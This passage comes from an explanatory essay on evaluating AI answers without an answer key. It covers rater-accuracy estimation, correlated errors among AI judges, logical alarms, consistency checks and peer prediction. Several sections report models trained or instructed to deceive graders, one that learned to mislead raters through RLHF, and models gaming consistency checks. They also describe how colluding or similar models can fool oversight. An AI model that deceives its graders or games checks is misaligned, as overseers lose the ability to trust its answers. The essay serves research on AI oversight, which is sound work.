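The formula also assumes that each rater is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. This may not be true of doctors, since a cautious one might catch nearly every illness but also raise many false alarms. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already developed a more general method for medical records. It estimates a separate error rate for each clinician and each true category, and works with more than two categories.

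The *EM algorithm* (expectation-maximisation) starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates as if that guess were correct, then uses those rates to calculate the probability of each answer in each case. It re-estimates the error rates from these probabilities and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

The result can differ from the majority's judgement. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example that could describe three doctors checking a patient for an illness that 20% of patients have. The first two say she has it, and the third says she doesn't.

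| | Says "ill" when the patient is ill | Says "ill" when the patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 75% | 40% |
| Second doctor | 65% | 30% |
| Third doctor | 90% | 20% |

If the patient is ill, the chance of this pattern is $0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.10$, and if she is well it is $0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.80$. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives 0.00975 and 0.0768, so the probability that she is ill is only 11%. The first two doctors raise many false alarms, and the third rarely misses the illness.

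With two categories, three raters provide just enough data to solve for their accuracies. Their answers to a question can form eight patterns, whose shares add up to 100%, so seven of the shares are independent. The seven unknowns are how often the right answer is yes, and each rater's accuracy when it is yes and when it is no. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) solves these equations directly and again finds two possible solutions.

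He tested this on US census records, using small neural networks to predict whether people had a job. In one sample of 20,000 records, the counts he reports imply that the method estimated three networks' accuracies as 85.6%, 69.3% and 71.6%. The true figures were 85.9%, 69.3% and 70.9%. Labelling each record using the method's estimates would have produced 1,720 errors, compared with 3,003 for a majority vote and 2,000 for always choosing the more common label.

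Corrada-Emmanuel made the networks unusually independent by training each on different people and different facts about those people, and by searching through about 100 ways of dividing up the facts to find a suitable one. He stresses that the theory doesn't guarantee that anyone can build three such raters for a given task.

### When two raters share their mistakes

Suppose the three raters are still right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, but raters 2 and 3 went to the same medical school and are both wrong on 16% of questions, instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. They then agree on 82% of questions instead of 62%. Each still agrees with rater 1 as often as before.

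| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if raters 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Rater 2 | 80% | 80% | 99% |
| Rater 3 | 70% | 70% | 83% |

Rater 1 is the most accurate but now appears to be the least accurate, because the method attributes all agreement to the truth. It therefore treats the mistakes that raters 2 and 3 share as evidence that both are accurate, and rater 1's disagreement with them as evidence of error.

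All three estimates are possible accuracies, so they don't reveal the problem. Raters 2 and 3 would have to agree on more than 83% of questions before the formula gave one of them an accuracy above 100%. Corrada-Emmanuel's version has a more sensitive check for correlated errors. The true accuracies on a finite test are fractions, so if solving the equations produces an irrational number, the errors were not exactly independent. But the solutions can still be fractions when errors are correlated, and the check doesn't measure how far wrong the estimates are.

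If the clinic knows which raters share errors, it can avoid putting them in the same group of three. Suppose raters 2 and 3 share errors, and a fourth rater's errors are independent of the others'. The clinic could then assess raters 1, 2 and 4 together, followed by 1, 3 and 4. Fu and colleagues let users specify which sources depend on each other for this reason. The accuracy estimates can still be wrong if raters share errors and nobody has noticed.

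### How alike language models' mistakes are

A clinic could easily use three AI models from different companies as raters. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested how similar such models' mistakes are. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% if their errors were independent. If they agree on 88%, they are about 36% of the way from chance agreement to full agreement, so CAPA is 0.36. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

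Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The questions' difficulty explained little of this trend.

Nine models also judged the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Goel and colleagues note that these are correlations, and that proving similarity causes the bias would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

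*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models also made similar errors even when their developers and designs differed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

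Errors in the answer key may account for part of this overlap. If two models are each right on 95% of four-option questions, with independent errors, and the key is wrong on 5%, then both models are right and the key is wrong on most of the questions where both lose a point. They would appear to share a wrong answer on about 90% of those questions. Weaker models make more mistakes of their own, so the effect is smaller for them. Key errors could therefore explain some of the finding that better models err more alike, but not the strong overlap among models that are often wrong.

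### How much a larger panel adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what correlated errors cost a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors, $\rho$, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth:

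$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

Adding more such judges can't raise the panel's effective number of independent judges above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Its best member scored 71.8% alone, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges.

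Kohli's answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, and he deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Some of the errors the models share may therefore be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. By the same measure, human raters were worth four to six independent votes. That comparison is biased in people's favour, because a mistake that most of them make becomes part of the key and is never counted as an error.

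A correlation of this size would badly mislead the three-rater method. If three raters have the same accuracy $p$ and each pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, their rescaled agreement is

$$c = (2p-1)^2 + \rho\left[1-(2p-1)^2\right],$$

and the method reports an accuracy of $(1+\sqrt{c})/2$. On yes-or-no questions with $\rho = 0.39$, three models that are right 68% of the time would appear to be right 84% of the time. Three that were only guessing, but whose guesses were correlated to this degree, would appear to be right 81% of the time.

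Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, many with an indisputable answer, such as which of two numbers is larger. If two models accept false claims at rates $f_1$ and $f_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

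$$f_1f_2 + \rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)f_2(1-f_2)}.$$

Each model's judgement of a claim was taken both from its written answer and from *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. With written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

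The formula shows why the graders' accuracy can matter more than their variety. Suppose the clinic has two AI graders that each accept 10% of wrong answers, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both accept the same wrong answer 4.2% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate grader from another model family, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, would reduce this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving one grader's error rate would reduce it to 2.9%.

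To make this choice, the clinic needs the error rates and the correlation, which it can measure only on cases whose answers it knows. On other cases, it can still catch some shared mistakes without assuming the graders' errors are independent, because a grader that accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them.

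## Logical checks that need no answer key

Disagreements between two graders also reveal errors. Suppose two doctors mark ten of an adviser's answers right or wrong, and disagree on six. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so they have made at least six errors between them. If both had graded eight or more answers correctly, they would have made at most four. At least one of them is therefore less than 80% accurate on these ten answers, whatever the correct grades are.

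This also works for a larger panel. On each question, either everyone who said "right" is mistaken or everyone who said "wrong" is, so there are at least as many errors as votes on the smaller side. Unlike the three-rater method, the calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent. But it gives only an upper limit on the graders' accuracy, not an estimate.

### An alarm for a panel of graders

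Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) turned this idea into an alarm in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*. The user sets a requirement, for example that every grader must mark more than half of the right answers correctly, and more than half of the wrong ones. Software then checks, for every possible number of wrong answers, whether each grader's marks could meet the requirement. If no number works for all the graders, the alarm goes off.

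They tried it on 281 answers to arithmetic problems by PaLM 2, an older Google model. Three other models had graded the answers.

| | Marked wrong | Marked right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | 135 |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 254 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 47 |

Mistral Large marked only 27 answers wrong. If it caught more than half of the wrong answers, there were at most 53 of them. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 answers right, so if it recognised more than half of the right answers, there were at most 93 of those. That makes at most 146 answers in total, but there were 281. So Mistral Large missed at least half of the wrong answers, GPT-4 Turbo missed at least half of the right ones, or both.

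Both graders had in fact failed the requirement. The dataset's answer key lists 237 wrong answers and 44 right ones. Mistral Large caught 26 of the wrong answers, while GPT-4 Turbo caught 211 but recognised only 21 of the right ones. The alarm did not go off for Mistral Large paired with Claude Haiku, because both could have met the requirement if between 12 and 53 answers had been wrong. The check therefore did not detect Mistral Large, which missed 89% of the errors, until the researchers compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had the opposite bias.

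### Twenty-five comparisons

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the alarm to tests with more than two possible grades. Its example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. In each one, the graders, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors, read two chatbots' answers and decide whether the first is better, the second is better, or they tie.

Let $R_{i\ell}$ be the number of times grader $i$ gives grade $\ell$, and $Q_\ell$ the unknown number of items for which $\ell$ is correct. A grader can be right about at most $R_{i\ell}$ of those items. If every grader must be right on more than a share $t$ of them, then

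$$Q_\ell < \frac{\min_i R_{i\ell}}{t}$$

for every grade. The alarm rings if the largest whole numbers that satisfy this add up to fewer items than the test contains.

| | First is better | Second is better | Tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades from GPT-4 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Grades from the authors | 4 | 18 | 3 | 25 |
| Most the key can hold if both must exceed 50% | 7 | 19 | 5 | 31 |
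| Most the key can hold if both must exceed two-thirds | 5 | 14 | 4 | 23 |

Corrada-Emmanuel's counts show that the alarm doesn't ring when both graders must exceed 50% on every grade, although he reports that it does. That requirement allows a key of up to 31 items, and the test has only 25. For instance, if the authors' grades were all correct, GPT-4 would still exceed 50% on every grade: it would be right on 3 of 4 items where the first answer is better, 10 of 18 where the second is better, and all 3 ties. The alarm rings only if the requirement is stricter, such as more than two-thirds.

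Both graders fail the 50% requirement when judged against a majority vote of other human experts. GPT-4 matched the vote on only 1 of the 4 items where the first answer was better, and the authors matched it on only 1 of 7 ties. (The paper's text swaps the two graders' results, but the column totals in its tables show which are which.) So at the 50% requirement, the alarm missed a real failure.

This version of the alarm uses only each grader's totals. If two doctors each mark five of ten answers right but disagree on all ten, their totals are identical and the alarm cannot go off, even though comparing their grades question by question would reveal at least ten errors. Corrada-Emmanuel describes a stronger version that makes this comparison.

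### No false alarms, but many missed ones

The alarm rings only when no possible answer key would let every grader meet the requirement. If a correct key exists, at least one grader must have failed, so the alarm is never false. If the questions are too ambiguous to have correct answers, the test may be at fault instead.

The alarm doesn't show which grader failed. If we treat a doubtful answer key as one more grader, the key itself may be wrong. In the clinic's first test, adviser B differed from the doctors' key on 14 of 100 questions. If we required both to be right at least 94 times, a question-by-question alarm would go off, because 14 disagreements mean at least 14 errors and the two would be allowed only 12 between them. B was right 95 times and the doctors 85, but someone who trusted the doctors would blame B.

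Adviser A agreed with the doctors on every question, so no requirement could set off the alarm for that pair, even though both were wrong on the same 15 questions. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues stress that the alarm can never prove that all the graders are working correctly. They recommend panels large enough that a few graders are more likely to fail than all of them together. A large panel may not be enough for AI graders, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

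### Contradictions within one model

A single model's forecasts can also contradict each other. If a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and we can tell before the tournament starts.

Someone who doesn't know the right answers may still know how they must relate to each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using rules about these relationships to evaluate models that people can't grade directly, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*.

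Chess engines were the best test available at the time because they already played far better than any human. Rotating a chess position with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who should win. Yet in about 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, rotation changed the evaluation given by the engine Leela Chess Zero by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In one position from a master-level game, the engine estimated Black's winning chances at 68%, but at 0% after the move it had recommended.

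These failures were rare. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many of the large failures when they used a search algorithm to look for positions that would make the engine contradict itself, instead of testing random positions. Giving the engine eight times as much search per position reduced failures by a factor of three to seven.

The language models of 2023 did much worse at forecasting. For 11% of questions, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. In 59% of cases, its answers strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. In a legal test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. These pairs of decisions are clearly indefensible, even though nobody can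 check whether a suspect who stayed in jail would have reoffended.

A contradiction proves an error only if the questions are related in the way the evaluator thinks. "Is this drug safe?" and "Is this drug dangerous?" are not exact opposites, since a drug may be safe for most patients and dangerous for some. Researchers often have a language model write the reworded or negated questions, so some apparent contradictions may come from badly written questions. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, but in Fluri and colleagues' rewording test, this variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations.

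### Three probabilities that cannot all be right

In one example from *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked a model questions about a stock's return the next day, measured in standard deviations. They asked each question in a separate session.

| Event | Probability given |
|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 40.00% |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 38.33% |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 81.67% |

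The first two events together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 81.67%. They add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points too low. The errors in the three answers must total at least 3.34 points, so at least one answer is off by 1.11 points or more.

Someone could profit from this by betting at the model's odds, using tickets that each pay a dollar if their event happens. She buys tickets for the first two events, for 40.00 and 38.33 cents, and sells one for the third at 81.67 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, she collects a dollar on one of her tickets and owes a dollar on the one she sold. Otherwise no ticket pays. Either way, she keeps 3.34 cents.

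A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a *Dutch book*. A set of probabilities is coherent if some consistent view of the world would produce it. Bruno de Finetti proved that this is true exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against those probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar therefore measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In the example this is 1.11 cents, because the bettor stakes a dollar on each of three events. The measure also equals the smallest possible size of the model's worst error.

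Researchers tested 15 models on 14 related events for each of 100 combinations of stock and day. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts for 95% of the questions, so its incoherence was mostly not random. Irrelevant remarks, such as a user's comment that their phone battery was at 70%, increased its incoherence.

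GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it was asked about all 14 events in a single prompt, where it could make the numbers add up. Evaluators should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, since a single prompt may only test the model's arithmetic.

### How much a passed check is worth

Coherent forecasts can be completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's probabilities are all 0 or 1 and are consistent with each other, so nobody can make a Dutch book against the forecaster.

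In practice, more coherent models tend to be more accurate. The *Brier score* measures accuracy as the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Across the 15 models, rankings by coherence and by Brier score correlated at 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

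*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found that this link is stronger for some checks than for others. It tested forecasters against ten rules on two sets of questions, one from forecasting websites and one written from news articles.

| Correlation between violations and Brier score | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
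| The probability of P times that of Q given P equals that of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, forecasters that broke the simplest rule more often tended to be slightly more accurate. The rule about conditional probabilities was a much better guide to accuracy. But consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because stronger models are better at both logic and forecasting. Error rates on college-level MMLU questions, which are unrelated to the forecasts, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, not far below those for the ten checks combined.

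Comparing different models therefore cannot show whether a particular answer deserves more trust because it passed. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, looked at answers from the same model. One problem asks how likely a textile plant is to close, given reports from several newspapers with different track records. In separate sessions, the model estimates this probability, the probability that one of the newspapers is careful, and the probability of closure if that newspaper is careful and if it is careless. The correct values fit together:

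$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

The first product covers the case where the newspaper is careful, and the second covers the case where it is careless. If a model's direct answer differs from the sum of its two products by ten points, the errors in the direct answer and the sum must add up to at least ten points.

Potash tested seven current models. GPT-6.1 Sol's two figures differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. All seven models nearly always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1, so evaluators now need harder checks to find contradictions.

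When the two figures clearly disagreed, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they nearly matched, depending on the model. The clinic could use such disagreements to decide which answers to send to a doctor, but not to decide which figure to keep. In these cases, the sum was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

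Even when the figures nearly matched, the average error was equivalent to about 5 to 10 percentage points for a probability near 50%. Some of this error came from problems that used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, because a model can reasonably interpret those words in different ways.

How much we learn from a passed check depends on how many errors the check would have exposed. If a share $e$ of answers are wrong and the check exposes a share $d$ of those, without ever flagging a right answer, the share of wrong answers among those that pass is

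$$\frac{e(1-d)}{1-ed}.$$

Suppose 20 of an adviser's 100 answers are wrong. If rewording the questions exposes 5 of them, 15 of the remaining 95 are still wrong, so an answer that passes the check has about a 16% chance of being wrong, down from 20%. A check that exposed 16 would reduce the chance to about 5%. The clinic needs some questions with known answers to find out which kind of check it has.

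### Training a model to pass

Making forecasts consistent always improves them a little. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance to an event happening and a 60% chance to it not happening. Lowering both by five points makes them add up to 100%. If the event happens, the sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.61 to 0.605, and if it doesn't, the sum falls from 0.41 to 0.405. The improvement is tiny because almost all of the error comes from not knowing whether the event will happen.

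Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusts a model's forecasts in this way, using related questions it generates. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program used, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Strong violations of the rule about opposites fell from 11% to 3%, but violations on reworded questions rose from 13% to 17%.

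A model trained only to pass these checks could also take shortcuts. If it answers 50% to every question, it satisfies the rule about opposites and stays consistent when a question is reworded. A rule about conditional probabilities would catch this, since 0.5 times 0.5 is not 0.5. Using many different rules therefore makes shortcuts harder, but the forecaster who is certain of a 150% rise still satisfies all of them.

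Training can also make a check less informative. In the example above, rewording the questions exposed 5 of the adviser's 20 errors. Training for consistency might correct those 5 answers, or it might teach the adviser to give the same wrong answer however the clinic words the question. In the second case, all 100 answers pass the check but 20 are still wrong, and the clinic no longer has any warning about the 5 that rewording had exposed.

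The same ambiguity affects a model's statements about its own behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that the rules it states predict what it does. If a stated rule is that the model refuses a certain kind of request, but the model complies, training can either make the model refuse or relax the rule to predict compliance. Both outcomes are consistent, but a developer who wanted the model to refuse would accept only the first.

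Training a model for accuracy also seems to make it somewhat more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to forecast, and its violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15% overall, although it got worse at the rule about opposites. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes adding a penalty for incoherence, which needs no labels and so could apply to questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. But a coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate, so developers would also need to train on questions with known outcomes.

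Developers can keep some checks out of training and use them only for testing. Paleka and colleagues also suggest having a second model search for questions that make the first contradict itself. Both measures would make it harder for a model to learn to pass the checks without learning the subject. But they would not expose adviser A if it held the doctors' 15 mistaken beliefs consistently, because it would give the same wrong answers however the clinic phrased its questions.

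## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Besides checking a model's answers against each other, evaluators can compare them with answers from people or other models and see which answers help predict the rest. This sometimes identifies the right answer even when most people are wrong.

The 1982 SAT, an American university entrance exam, asked how many turns a small circle makes as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The test's writers thought the answer was 3, because the large circle's edge is three times as long as the small one's. That would be right for a straight path of the same length, but going around a circle adds one more turn, so the answer is 4. According to Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong*, 4 wasn't among the options. Only three of the 300,000 students reported the mistake, and every exam had to be rescored.

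Suppose someone who knows no geometry asks Alice and Bob a geometry question and has each guess the other's answer. Bob says 3 and expects Alice to say 3. Alice says 4, but she can see why 3 is tempting and expects Bob to say it. Only Alice guessed correctly, which suggests that she knows something Bob doesn't. The rule in the slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) is to rate Alice above Bob if she predicts his answer and he fails to predict hers.

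The rule is easy to cheat. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone could predict honestly but give a random answer, which nobody else could guess. The rule also rewards people who honestly hold unusual views. If Alice sincerely believed the answer was 7 and knew that most people say 3, she would still beat Bob.

### Paying for honest answers

Economists had already designed scoring rules that are harder to cheat. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which asks people for their own answer and for the share of people they expect to give each answer. People earn points if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted, and also if their own predictions are accurate.

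Suppose 10% of a large class say 4 and 90% say 3. Those who say 3 expect 2% of the class to say 4, and those who say 4 expect 10%. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share. Prelec uses a geometric average, which is about 2.35% for the answer 4 and 97.2% for the answer 3. With natural logarithms, 4 scores $\log(10/2.35) = 1.45$ and 3 scores $\log(90/97.2) = -0.08$. The minority scores higher because the majority underestimated its size.

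In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser removed the second question, so that each rater gives only a rating. They called their method *peer prediction*. The system uses the rating to predict what another rater, chosen at random, will report, and pays the first rater according to how accurate the prediction was. If a doctor thinks an adviser's answer is bad, other doctors are more likely to think so too. If the doctor reports that it is good anyway, the prediction would be worse and the payment lower.

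Miller and colleagues proved that honest rating is an *equilibrium* if the raters start from the same beliefs, meaning that no rater can expect to gain by being dishonest while everyone else is honest. But *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that there are other equilibria, and that uninformative ones can reward raters at least as well. For example, if every doctor passes every answer without reading it, each report predicts the others perfectly.

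### How language models can score each other

Qiu and colleagues adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. One participant acts as the source and another as the target. A third model, the predictor, estimates how likely the target was to write the answer it gave, first without seeing the source's answer and then after reading it. The source's score is

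$$\log \Pr(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \log \Pr(\text{target}).$$

Suppose the predictor gives adviser C's answer a probability of 0.25. After reading adviser A's answer, it raises this to 0.5, so A scores $\log 0.5 - \log 0.25 = 0.69$. If adviser B's answer instead lowers the probability to 0.2, B scores $\log 0.2 - \log 0.25 = -0.22$. Neither score depends on whether C was right. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants, scoring each one's answer on how much it helps predict the other's, and adds up each participant's scores.

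The prompt describes the participants as two students, Alice and Bob. It contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. The program measures the probability the predictor assigns to each word in Bob's actual answer, so the score depends on whole explanations, not just final answers.

Subtracting the second term makes uninformative answers less attractive. If every participant always wrote "pass", a predictor that had seen earlier examples would assign "pass" a probability close to 1 with or without the source's answer, so everyone would score about zero.

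Qiu and colleagues justify the method with the same intuition as the circle question, that a participant who knows more can simulate one who knows less but not the reverse. The formula doesn't quite capture this. If the predictor's probabilities obey Bayes' rule, then

$$\log \frac{\Pr(\text{target} \mid \text{source})}{\Pr(\text{target})} = \log \frac{\Pr(\text{source} \mid \text{target})}{\Pr(\text{source})},$$

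so Alice and Bob earn exactly the same from each other. Only a third participant can separate them, and the highest score goes to whoever's answers reveal most about everyone else's. Real language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, which may be why the method often worked with only two participants.

### What the two theorems promise

The first theorem extends a result by Schoenebeck and Yu. It assumes that all participants and predictors share the same prior beliefs, meaning that they agree on the probability of each combination of answers before seeing any. Under this assumption, honest answers and honest predictions form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score.

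Under these conditions, a source's average score for a given target is the *mutual information* between their answers, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. Changing an answer by some fixed rule can remove information about the other answers but can't add any, so a participant can't raise its average score by disguising what it believes.

"Honest" here means reporting one's own belief, which may be false. If every participant believes the small circle turns three times, they are all being honest when they answer 3. The theorem also allows dishonest strategies to tie with honesty. If all the participants swapped yes and no, their answers would be just as informative about one another, so they could score as well by lying together as by being honest.

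The second theorem drops the assumption of identical beliefs. It requires instead that participants and predictors are drawn at random from the same population, that their beliefs differ only within set limits, and that there are many of both. With high probability, honest answering is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ on average by deviating. For example, with four possible answers, both of the theorem's limits on beliefs set to 1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a probability of 95%, the formula requires well over a thousand participants and as many predictors, far more than the experiments used.

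Both theorems describe participants that try to maximise their scores. Most language models have never been trained on such a score, so experiments are needed to find out whether the method can evaluate them.

### Results with small predictors

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine. They rewrote the questions to require free-form answers and used the answer keys only to check the results. A predictor with 7 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size) tended to give higher scores to larger models when it scored Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

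The correlation between the scores and accuracy depended on the subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A clinic would have to find out which of these subjects its own questions resemble.

In the training experiment, the researchers first lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The model recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor that produced the scores had only 0.135 billion parameters. It recovered less when the reward came from a model that graded the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. Four copies of one model wrote the answers, and only one was instructed to deceive, so an honest majority helped the predictor.

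To compare peer prediction with model judges more fully, the researchers instructed copies of the same model to answer either honestly or deceptively, and had the judges rate each answer from 1 to 10. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judges' ratings were a worse guide to honesty than guessing. Peer prediction became better at detecting deception as the size gap grew, and still worked when the models giving answers were over 100 times larger than the model making the predictions.

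Qiu and colleagues explain this surprising result by comparing the predictor to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of the case without a witness, while a weak juror relies on the witness and so predicts much worse after a misleading account. The same trend appeared when one participant was a model from the 2024 experiment described earlier, which had learned to mislead raters through ordinary RLHF.

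The trend isn't smooth, though. When the participants were an honest and a deceptive copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a predictor of 0.5 billion parameters, 44% with 3 billion and 74% with 7 billion.

Detecting deception also differs from detecting mistakes. The next table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

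| Size of predictor or judge (billion parameters) | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, but the change of sign matters because it means that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones with the two largest predictors. An ordinary judge about as large as the strongest participants had the best result in the table, so peer prediction looks most useful when no such judge is available.

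Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing a predictor by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers. This still requires an answer key, and it works only if the predictor that does best on those questions also does best on the ones nobody can check.

### Coordinated lies and shared mistakes

The theorems cover the case where one participant deviates while the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four in which one, two or three participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored better. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

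Another test used three honest and three deceptive models from different families, and the honest models still tended to score higher. This is encouraging, but the deceptive models were separately told to give false answers and could not agree on which ones to give. Models that coordinated their lies would predict each other's answers better. Qiu and colleagues propose using large, varied groups to make collusion harder, but regard this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

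Participants can also make the same mistakes without colluding. The table gives the total that each of the three raters from earlier would earn on average from an ideal predictor. The raters were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and we assume that half of the correct answers are "yes".

| | Errors independent | Raters 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 (90% right) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Rater 2 (80% right) | 0.15 | 0.34 |
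| Rater 3 (70% right) | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The scores rank the raters correctly when the raters' errors are independent, but they put the best rater last when raters 2 and 3 share enough errors to agree on 82% of questions. Like the three-rater method, peer prediction gives raters higher scores for sharing mistakes, which is a serious problem for any panel of language models.

### Knowledge that only one participant has

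Suppose only one adviser notices that two drugs interact dangerously. Mentioning the interaction won't help the predictor guess the other advisers' answers, and may make its guesses worse. The adviser would probably score higher by giving the usual advice. It could also raise its score by explaining why the others will overlook the interaction, as Alice could explain why 3 is tempting, but then the adviser would be rewarded for explaining the common mistake and not for its own answer.

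Qiu and colleagues recommend a large and varied pool here too, so that no participant can be sure that it alone knows something. This helps only if another participant does know it. A model that surpassed all the others would often know things that none of them knew, and evaluators most need help with such a model.

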